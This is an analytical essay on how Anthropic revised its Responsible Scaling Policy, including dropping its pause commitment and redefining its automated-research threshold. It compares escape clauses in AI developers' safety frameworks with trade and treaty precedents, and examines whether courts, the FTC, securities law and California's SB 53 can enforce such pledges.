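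Amodei still sees a use for capability thresholds. WPXI reports that he wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A regulator applying that law would face the same grey zone. Amodei could answer that a law would at least bind his competitors too, but then the case for releasing a developer from its pledge would rest mostly on competition and very little on ambiguity.

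### A pledge that stopped doing its job

Karnofsky wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out rules that governments might adopt, and build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

At ASL-3, the policy did much of what Karnofsky wanted. To make its models hard to misuse, Anthropic had to build classifiers into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get the firms that distributed its models to run the same protections. This took people from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky doubts they would have managed it without a publicly declared goal. At ASL-4, the goal was too remote to organise anyone's work, so he thinks the policy no longer served this purpose.

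The roadmap of achievable goals is a fair replacement for that part of the policy. When Anthropic set its goal for finding ways around its own weapons classifiers, it had only "moderate confidence" of success, yet by its own assessment it finished early. However, it had chosen a goal it already had a technical plan for, so we can't infer from this result how well the roadmap would work for a problem nobody knew how to solve.

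The public's purpose also differed from Karnofsky's. People who relied on the pause commitment wanted protection in case the safeguards fell behind, and a goal that Anthropic is allowed to miss without pausing does not provide it.

### How a costly trigger distorts risk assessment

Suppose a restaurant promises to close for a month whenever its chef finds signs of rats. One evening the chef hears scratching behind the wall. He can keep the restaurant open without lying if he attributes the noise to the pipes and decides not to move the freezer to check.

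Karnofsky thinks that the threat of a pause put Anthropic's staff in a similar position when they assessed the company's models. They had to decide which tests to trust, how hard to try to bring out a model's abilities, and whether a result was close enough to the line to matter. He also felt pressure to judge that new safeguards were on track. A harsh penalty may therefore weaken a pledge, because it gives the people who decide whether the penalty applies more reason to say that it does not.

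This is Karnofsky's best argument. But the restaurant's customers would probably ask for an outside inspector before agreeing to drop the promise. An assessor who loses nothing when the developer pauses has less reason to favor a low estimate.

Removing the trigger didn't guarantee a convincing assessment either. Anthropic published its first Risk Report alongside the new policy in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the size, questions and framing of a staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. These weaknesses don't prove bias, but they remained after the threat of a pause had gone.

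Using an outside assessor would not fully answer Karnofsky's objections. If a pause would do no good, an honest finding that the model had crossed the line would only bring on a useless pause sooner. He also warns that few organisations are both expert and independent enough to do the assessment. But these objections apply to particular triggers and assessors, and distorted judgment by itself is a reason to change who judges.

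### Changes made just before they mattered

Anthropic twice reduced its commitments shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a 2023 promise that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define ASL-4 and the tests that would warn a model was approaching it. It argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into numbered levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. By then it had described the abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, which fulfilled part of the 2023 promise, but it had not provided the detailed warning tests.

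On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to get around a model's filters than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

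That reasoning is plausible. But Karnofsky also recalls that some colleagues had understood ASL-3 to require protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers an unrealistic goal in the time they had. He doesn't say that this prompted the change. Still, Anthropic concluded that it did not need the stronger protection just when it would otherwise have had to provide it.

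Anthropic also revised its new threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. The threshold is the point at which AI dramatically speeds up its own development. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model could reach it if it was able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The table shows how Anthropic defined the other route, which depends on the pace of progress.

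| Version | Pace needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year |
| 3.1 (April) | Double the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July) | Double that pace, and also double the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models |

Under both later versions, Anthropic can count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, and automation must plausibly explain much of that doubling. The April version also required that the trend "could" lead to further acceleration, but since July further acceleration has had to seem likely.

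Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one and make training 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective.

To illustrate the July change, suppose Anthropic's models once improved by 12 points a year, and would now improve by 8 without AI's help but improve by 18 with it. They would meet the April requirement for pace, because 18 is more than twice 8, but not the July one, because 18 is less than twice 12.

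Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the change. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of a takeoff, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may simply continue at a steady pace. But it raised the threshold on 8 July, and METR later thought the models Anthropic had a week after that might already have crossed it.

### Has Anthropic crossed the research threshold?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is very uncertain. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually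 slow.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. Replacing the whole research staff therefore still seemed some way off.

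These figures do not establish whether the pace has doubled in the sense the policy requires. If the earlier pace is set at 1 and AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, the pace without that contribution would be about 1.18, and the current pace of 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. The ratio would be higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period, because the pace without AI would then be lower.

People who know the evidence well have disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had, after reading METR's report and the July policy. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers only the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the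 company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report.

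Anthropic changed its position within weeks. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published its assessment that its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. On 10 November, Zinner reports, it told the investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and partly on a forecast of future models. The last two statements are compatible because the 9 November assessment covered only one model.

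Outsiders cannot properly check that forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster.

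The declaration fits Karnofsky's theory that a company will admit more when an admission does not force it to pause. It also fits the argument for outside assessors, because METR had published its findings five days earlier. And a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to tell investors about risks. We can't tell from one case which mattered most.

### Four tests for an honest revision

A developer that says it has learned something should be able to pass these tests:

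1. It relies on evidence that was unavailable when it made the pledge. If it simply made a mistake, it should say so, and it has a weaker claim to be excused.
2. It makes the change before the trigger is near, when it has less to gain from a convenient answer.
3. It is as ready to tighten the pledge as to loosen it, because new evidence should sometimes show that the old rules were too lax.
4. It protects the same purpose by other means.

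Karnofsky would prefer people to judge a revision on its merits, with no presumption against change. That would be reasonable if outsiders could see the evidence. When they can't, the timing and direction of a developer's revisions help them judge whether the developer is following the evidence or its own interests.

The 2024 checkpoint change does fairly well. Anthropic had chosen the old threshold as a stopgap and replaced it after a year of learning about the threats, though it could have explained better what it learned. The change came seven months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, but the timing is hard to judge because the company did not report how close its models were to the old threshold. Anthropic tightened the policy by adding the threshold for AI research and loosened it by testing less often. Most importantly, a model that showed early signs of being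 able to survive unaided would still prompt more tests and faster preparation. The change was a legitimate correction and left the commitment to pause in place.

The removal of the pause commitment in 2026 is harder to justify. The ambiguous trial results were new, but Karnofsky's doubts about protecting model weights from states in time were not. Anthropic deserves some credit for acting before any model required ASL-4. But its leaders already thought a model might require it within two years, and less than nine months after the removal, the company declared that its new research threshold had been met.

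Its later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it broadened the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to include attacks comparable to COVID-19, rather than only far worse ones. But the threshold now also required that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist, not just help significantly. In July it made the research threshold harder to cross.

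The removal fails the last test most clearly. Risk Reports may reveal a danger and the roadmap may reduce it, but neither requires Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fall behind during a close race. The company's experience with ASL-4 justified setting more realistic safeguards and finding an outsider to judge when a model needed them. Anthropic could have done both and still promised to stop when the safeguards were not ready.

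## How should exceptions be written into a pledge in advance?

A developer that thinks it may need to depart from a pledge can write an escape clause into it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the pledge can then see when it might not hold, and the developer won't have to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the problem. This works only if outsiders can tell whether the exception applies. Most of the escape clauses AI developers have written are short, and Anthropic put its broadest one in a footnote.

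### The clauses so far

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contains a model clause for the case where cautious developers slow down and incautious ones rush ahead. The clause lets a cautious developer continue scaling if it believes that other developers' scaling poses unacceptably high risks and it has tried every other way to prevent them, including campaigning intensively for regulation. The developer must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. It must make clear that the catastrophic risks from AI systems, including its own, are immediate rather than hypothetical. It must also keep testing its models and work with governments on limits that would bind every developer.

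Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, with a narrower exception. It was meant for a situation in which an actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. A competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic also rejected the competitor argument. It might lower a model's safety level if dangerous information became more widely available, but not if other companies' language models had made it available, because it feared a "race to the bottom".

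Anthropic reversed this position in October 2024. As Williams and Freund explain, it could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" measures. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The change made the pause commitment much weaker against ordinary competition, but Anthropic left it out of its list of notable changes for that revision.

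OpenAI attached more conditions to its exception in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. It could adjust its safeguards if a rival developed or released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm rigorously that a rival had done so and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they were.

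The last condition is less strict than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 2. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 3 and still be more protective, so the most careless developer would set the minimum for everyone with such a clause. The judgment about overall risk would have to be the main limit on how far safeguards could fall.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not need to invoke an exception, because it had never promised to act alone. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later.

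The table compares the clauses that set conditions. Unlike the rest, the conditions in Anthropic's 2026 appendix bring stronger duties into force. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of Anthropic's policy.

| Clause | Trigger | Proof required | Notice | Who decides | What remains owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Others' scaling poses unacceptable risks | The developer's belief, with other avenues exhausted | Tell staff, board and authorities | The developer | Testing, and work toward limits for all |
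| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor threatens imminent global catastrophe | A compelling case, made public as far as possible | Consult governments | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Not stated | Acknowledge the overall risk | Not stated; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | A campaign for US regulation |
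| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's high-risk model lacks comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | Acknowledge the change publicly | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards better than the rival's |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic leads clearly, or all close competitors are careful | Clear or strong evidence | Not stated | Not stated; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Existing protections and Risk Reports, even if no trigger applies |

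None of these developers promised to wait a fixed period between announcing a departure and acting on it, and none said when a departure would end.

### From lowering safeguards to raising them

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. How much this difference matters depends on what Anthropic knows. In a close race, the two policies compare roughly as follows.

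| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| They have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards or a pause | Strong safeguards or a delay |
| They have weak safeguards | It may lower its own | No promise of strong safeguards |
| It cannot tell | Strong safeguards or a pause | No promise of strong safeguards |

The third case is likely to be common, because Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information it needs. Karnofsky defends the new default for that reason. A developer can hardly know how well its rivals protect their models, or even what their unreleased models can do. He thinks a promise to pause whenever it lacked evidence that its rivals were careless could commit it to something very costly that nobody considered a good idea. But not knowing what rivals do is different from knowing that they are reckless, and someone who wanted protection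 from Anthropic's own models would probably prefer the old default.

Anthropic also made the stronger duties harder to trigger than to end. Its promise to delay while it is ahead applies only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but the delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A careful drafter would require at least as much evidence to end a safety duty as to begin one.

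Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has a different weakness, which is that one secretive company can keep it from applying. Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor that has a model at the most advanced threshold or soon will. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic had strong assurance against catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals, it would publish its evidence or offer to share it privately. If all the relevant companies did the same, the promise could have some force. He still describes this part of the policy as a signal of intentions, and thinks solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism.

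Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead may seldom apply either. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else would soon have a comparable model.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's 2024 exception was still in force when the company replaced the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund compare three things it could have done:

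1. It could have kept the pause commitment and actually paused if its safeguards fell behind. By its own account, it would then have lost ground to other developers and lost its ability to do safety research.
2. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came. That would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
3. It could drop the commitment, explain why and introduce other measures. They prefer this option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow in practice.

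Their objection to using the clause is fair, but it applies to the new policy too. Under the new policy, Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little risk, though it must follow stricter reporting and approval rules to do so. Anthropic could have attached those rules to the old clause. The comparison leaves out this fourth option of keeping the same commitment with a better exception.

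Karnofsky considered whether Anthropic could have drafted the new policy and held it in reserve as its plan for when it invoked the clause. He didn't think this would obviously have been wrong, but he saw two drawbacks. Staff would have had two incompatible plans: the roadmap's achievable goals and the old policy's much more demanding safeguards. To avoid confusion, the company would have had to announce loudly that the roadmap came first, which would have undermined much of the benefit of keeping the old policy.

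Karnofsky also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone, though many people imagine that a developer's admission would shock governments into acting. He thinks that while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, such an admission would mainly show other companies how easily they could drop their own commitments. He says he would now tone down METR's language about "unacceptably high" and "immediate" risks. He had also proposed a much simpler clause that would let a developer stop following its commitments if someone who did not follow them was close to building a more capable model.

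Critics can reply that the admission was the most valuable part of METR's design. A developer that has to call its own scaling unsafe gives employees, journalists and legislators a plain statement to act on, and it will hesitate before making one. Anthropic avoided making that statement by rewriting the policy instead. Its Risk Reports may contain an equally serious finding in the future, but Williams and Freund expect a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and still defends deployment to provoke less reaction than a pause would.

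Karnofsky's arguments are also in slight tension with each other. He says that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. But if nobody would have minded the company invoking its clause, it could easily have avoided the pause, and staff had less to fear from finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

The most likely answer is that Anthropic could not count on the clause applying. The clause required a rival to be passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic said only that the dangerous race looked likely. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. Anthropic therefore could not honestly declare immediate danger.

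The board's power to amend the policy had no such conditions. In 2023 METR listed protection against rushed or opaque changes as part of a good policy, and Anthropic promised to publish updates before they took effect. Anthropic now allows itself to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A developer will seldom have to use a demanding escape clause if it can amend the whole pledge more easily.

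### Putting a price on departure

Trade negotiators have faced a similar problem. A government that promises low tariffs knows that a surge of imports may put it under irresistible pressure at home to raise them. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), concluded in 1947, lets the government protect the injured industry for a time. The government is expected to consult the exporting countries, which may withdraw equivalent concessions if the two sides cannot agree.

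In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explain why using an exception should carry a penalty. Governments don't know how much political pressure they will face, and they can't easily verify one another's claims about it. Each will therefore exaggerate the pressure unless departing from the agreement carries a penalty. A government will accept the penalty only when the pressure is severe, and accepting it shows that the government means to return to the agreement. Governments are then more willing to sign, because severe pressure won't force them to choose between political disaster and violating the agreement.

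Suppose a promisor loses 5 by invoking its escape clause. If leaving the pledge for a while is worth 8 to it, it gains 3 overall, so it invokes the clause. If leaving is worth only 3, it would lose 2 overall, so it stays. Nobody else has to know beforehand which situation it is in, because its choice reveals that.

To see what happens at other prices, suppose that breaking the pledge without invoking the clause would cost it 7 in lost trust.

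| Cost of invoking | If leaving is worth 3 | If leaving is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invokes, gaining 2 | Invokes, gaining 7 |
| 5 | Stays | Invokes, gaining 3 |
| 10 | Stays | Breaks the pledge, gaining 1 |

If the cost of invoking the clause is 1, the promisor leaves under ordinary pressure, so the pledge is nearly empty. If the cost is 10, the promisor stays under mild pressure, but under severe pressure it breaches without invoking the clause, and the public loses the announcement and the remaining duties that the clause would have secured. The cost of invoking the clause therefore has to be lower than the cost of plain breach.

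The cost of invoking an exception also has to be lower than the cost of amending the pledge. If invoking costs 5 and amending costs 2, the promisor will amend even when leaving is worth only 3, and when leaving is worth 8 it will gain 6 by amending instead of 3 by invoking. Anthropic's revision took a year of work and lost the company some people's trust, but it gave the company a lasting release, while the exception clause offered only a conditional one.

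A price shows how much a developer wants to leave a safety pledge, but not why, and this is a serious limitation. Leaving could be worth 8 because a reckless rival has made the pause dangerous, or because a large customer wants the next model. Governments in a trade agreement may be willing to excuse each other's domestic troubles because each may need the same favour later. The public never needs that favour from a developer, so it has good reason to insist on a specified trigger as well as a price.

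### Notice periods and the way back

Arms control treaties usually require a state to give notice before it withdraws. Under Article X of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and say what the events are. The United States and the Soviet Union used almost the same words in Article XV of their 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, but they required six months' notice.

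The withdrawing state decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, citing the efforts of other states and of terrorists to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and the spread of long-range missiles. The withdrawal took effect six months later. Russia called it a mistake but did not claim that the United States had broken the treaty. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms reduction agreement that had never come into force. So even a lawful withdrawal can have consequences that are not set out in the withdrawal clause.

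North Korea's case shows that a notice period can allow time for negotiation, but that a gap in the drafting can weaken it. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993. Talks with the United States followed, and in June it suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Article X does not settle whether a state can suspend a notice period and resume it ten years later. A developer that includes a notice period in its pledge should require the full period to start again after any suspension.

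These treaties let a state leave for good, but a promisor facing a temporary emergency may need only a suspension. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland (1995) describe the gold standard as a promise that allowed for suspension. A government on the gold standard promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. People understood that it might stop in a major war, when it needed to print money and borrow heavily, and that it would resume at the old price afterwards. Britain suspended gold payments in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed them in 1821. The United States suspended them during the Civil War and resumed them in 1879.

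Bordo and Kydland argue that governments could borrow more easily in wartime because lenders expected gold payments to resume, and so did not expect to be repaid in permanently debased money. The promise kept some of its value even while it was suspended. Everyone could also see whether there was a war, and a government would hardly go to war just to stop paying in gold. A race between AI developers has no such clear start or finish, which makes a suspension easier to abuse and harder to end.

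Resuming a suspended pledge on its old terms can also be a mistake. Britain returned to the gold standard at the pre-war price in 1925, which hurt its exporters considerably, and abandoned it six years later. A developer that resumed a suspended pause commitment might find that its old thresholds no longer measured the right abilities. It could promise to restore the same level of protection without promising to use the same tests.

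### A sample clause

Suppose a developer has promised to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind, and worries only about careless rivals. It could write an exception along these lines, though the periods are merely illustrative:

- **Trigger.** It may suspend the pause if a rival it names has a model past the same threshold without comparable safeguards, and someone other than the developer has confirmed this.
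- **Notice.** It publishes its evidence and its own estimate of the danger, then waits 30 days before resuming training. If it withdraws the notice, it must start again.
- **Price.** It forfeits a sum that it deposited when it made the pledge.
- **Remaining duties.** It keeps every safeguard it already has and goes on testing and reporting.
- **Expiry.** The suspension lapses after six months unless the developer gives new notice with fresh evidence.
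- **Amendment.** It may tighten the pledge at once, but a change that loosens it takes effect only after a year.

Asking for the developer's own estimate of the danger also addresses part of Karnofsky's complaint about METR's wording. A developer in the grey zone could truthfully write that it cannot show its model is safe, without claiming that catastrophe is near.

The developer would find some of these terms burdensome. Thirty days is a third of a three-month lead, and a company might reasonably negotiate for two weeks. A year is a long time to keep a faulty rule when models change every few months. But the delay would apply only when the developer wanted to promise less, so it could still correct a faulty test quickly if it showed that the new one was at least as strict.

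## Can courts and regulators hold a developer to its pledge?

A notice period or a forfeitable deposit restrains a developer only if somebody can enforce it. A member of the public who sued Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment would probably lose early in the case. The public gave Anthropic nothing in exchange, so the promise lacked what American courts call consideration.

Employees have a better case, because their work can count as consideration. But in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California let an employer drop such a promise. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it would find them other posts if theirs disappeared, so long as no change materially affected its business plan. The court held that the company could end this policy even if no such change had occurred. Under the ruling, an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable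 time and with reasonable notice, if it preserves benefits that employees have already earned. Anthropic kept its pause commitment for 29 months and gave the public no notice, though many of its staff knew that a change was under discussion.

### Reliance without a bargain

Courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* sets these conditions:

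- The promisor should reasonably have expected the promise to make someone act or hold back.
- Someone did so because of it.
- Only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice.

California's courts also require a clear promise and reasonable reliance. A Michigan township, Ypsilanti, lost a case against General Motors for lack of a promise. The company had sought tax relief from the township for its Willow Run car plant, and the plant's manager told a public meeting that, if demand was good, the investment would keep the plant producing and its workers employed. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order in 1993 because it thought the manager had expressed a hope, as companies usually do when they ask for tax relief.

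Anthropic's 2023 policy was much more definite than that. The company could still argue that nobody should have relied on a document its board could amend, and few people have described in detail what they did because of it. Even a successful claim might not lead to a pause, because section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". Suppose a researcher turned down a job that paid $50,000 a year more and stayed at Anthropic for two years. A judge might award her $100,000, but would be very unlikely to order the company to stop training its models.

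### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on the statement. Private citizens can't sue under Section 5.

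The agency has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, had promised not to rent out its customers' information. It rented the information anyway, then rewrote the policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged it with breaking the original promise and with unfairly applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one, and Gateway settled.

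By analogy, an AI developer that claims to follow its safety policy while ignoring it takes a real legal risk. A developer that openly drops a promise about future models is in a much stronger position, because it has not misled customers who buy access afterwards. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to people as consumers, which may be hard because most Anthropic customers are buying a coding assistant or a chatbot rather than trying to reduce the risk of a pandemic.

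The FTC can't normally fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order on privacy. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC has not publicly alleged that any of them broke a safety pledge.

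### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and they began trading on 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors now have legal rights that the public lacks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed. They don't have to prove that Anthropic intended to mislead them.

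Anthropic's lawyers evidently had such claims in mind. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company wrote that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff.

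Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that this could harm its business. Its old policy required a pause in that situation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, understands the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company soon delayed its next model anyway, but an investor who had read these warnings could hardly claim to have been promised a pause.

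A false statement of present fact would be riskier for Anthropic. If it told investors that all its models had certain protections when one did not, a warning that safeguards might fail would be a poor defence.

Statements outside a prospectus can also lead to liability under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Investors must show that the speaker misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. In March 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had misled Twitter's shareholders in 2022, partly by posting that his purchase of the company was "temporarily on hold". Twitter's shares fell 9.7% on the day of the post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026) reports that his appeal disputes both reliance and causation. A chief executive's informal remark about a pause could therefore cost a company a great deal, but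 only if investors lost money because of it. If a developer secretly skipped a promised safeguard and its shares rose, shareholders would have no loss to claim until the truth came out, and the people at risk would have no claim under this rule.

Some shareholders can also ask a court to review the directors' decisions. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anyone who owns at least $2 million of its stock (about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price) can sue to enforce this duty. But directors meet it if they are informed and disinterested and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A decision not to pause unilaterally would very probably meet that standard.

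### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns part of a developer's voluntary framework into a legal duty. It applies most fully to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

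The statute does not forbid a developer from weakening its framework. A company could replace "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing", cite competition as the reason, and still comply fully. The law sets no standard for a good justification. It also lets the company publish the new version after the change has taken effect, which Anthropic's 2023 policy did not allow.

The duty to explain still has some value. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, its main version history did not highlight the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. A rule like SB 53's would require a company to publish its reasons for a change of that size.

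The penalty is a weak deterrent. According to WGCU, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that the law leaves companies to write the standards and then judge whether they have met them. She also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good ones. Ball's point is a good reason to let developers amend their frameworks, but a weaker reason to let them lower the level of protection.

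Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic further limited what the law can enforce by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the RSP and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. If the Attorney General can enforce only the compliance framework, Anthropic could break every promise in the RSP, including its remaining promises to delay, without violating the duty to follow its framework. It also needed neither permission nor a justification under SB 53 to drop the pause commitment that February.

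The Attorney General could try to get around this separation in two ways. The first is to argue that the RSP is also a framework, which SB 53 defines broadly as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic would answer that the RSP is voluntary. The second, more promising way is to use the statute's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban covers statements in any document, so Anthropic can't safely claim in the RSP to have protections it lacks. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a promise that the company sincerely meant and later withdrew would normally qualify.

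### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The European Union relies on its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | What a developer must do when it changes its framework | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
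| New York | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General |
| EU | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a record of what changed and why | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the AI Act | European Commission |

The European code also limits what a developer may do after changing its framework. A signatory promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, which is fairly close to a pause commitment. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can demand information and impose much larger fines than California can.

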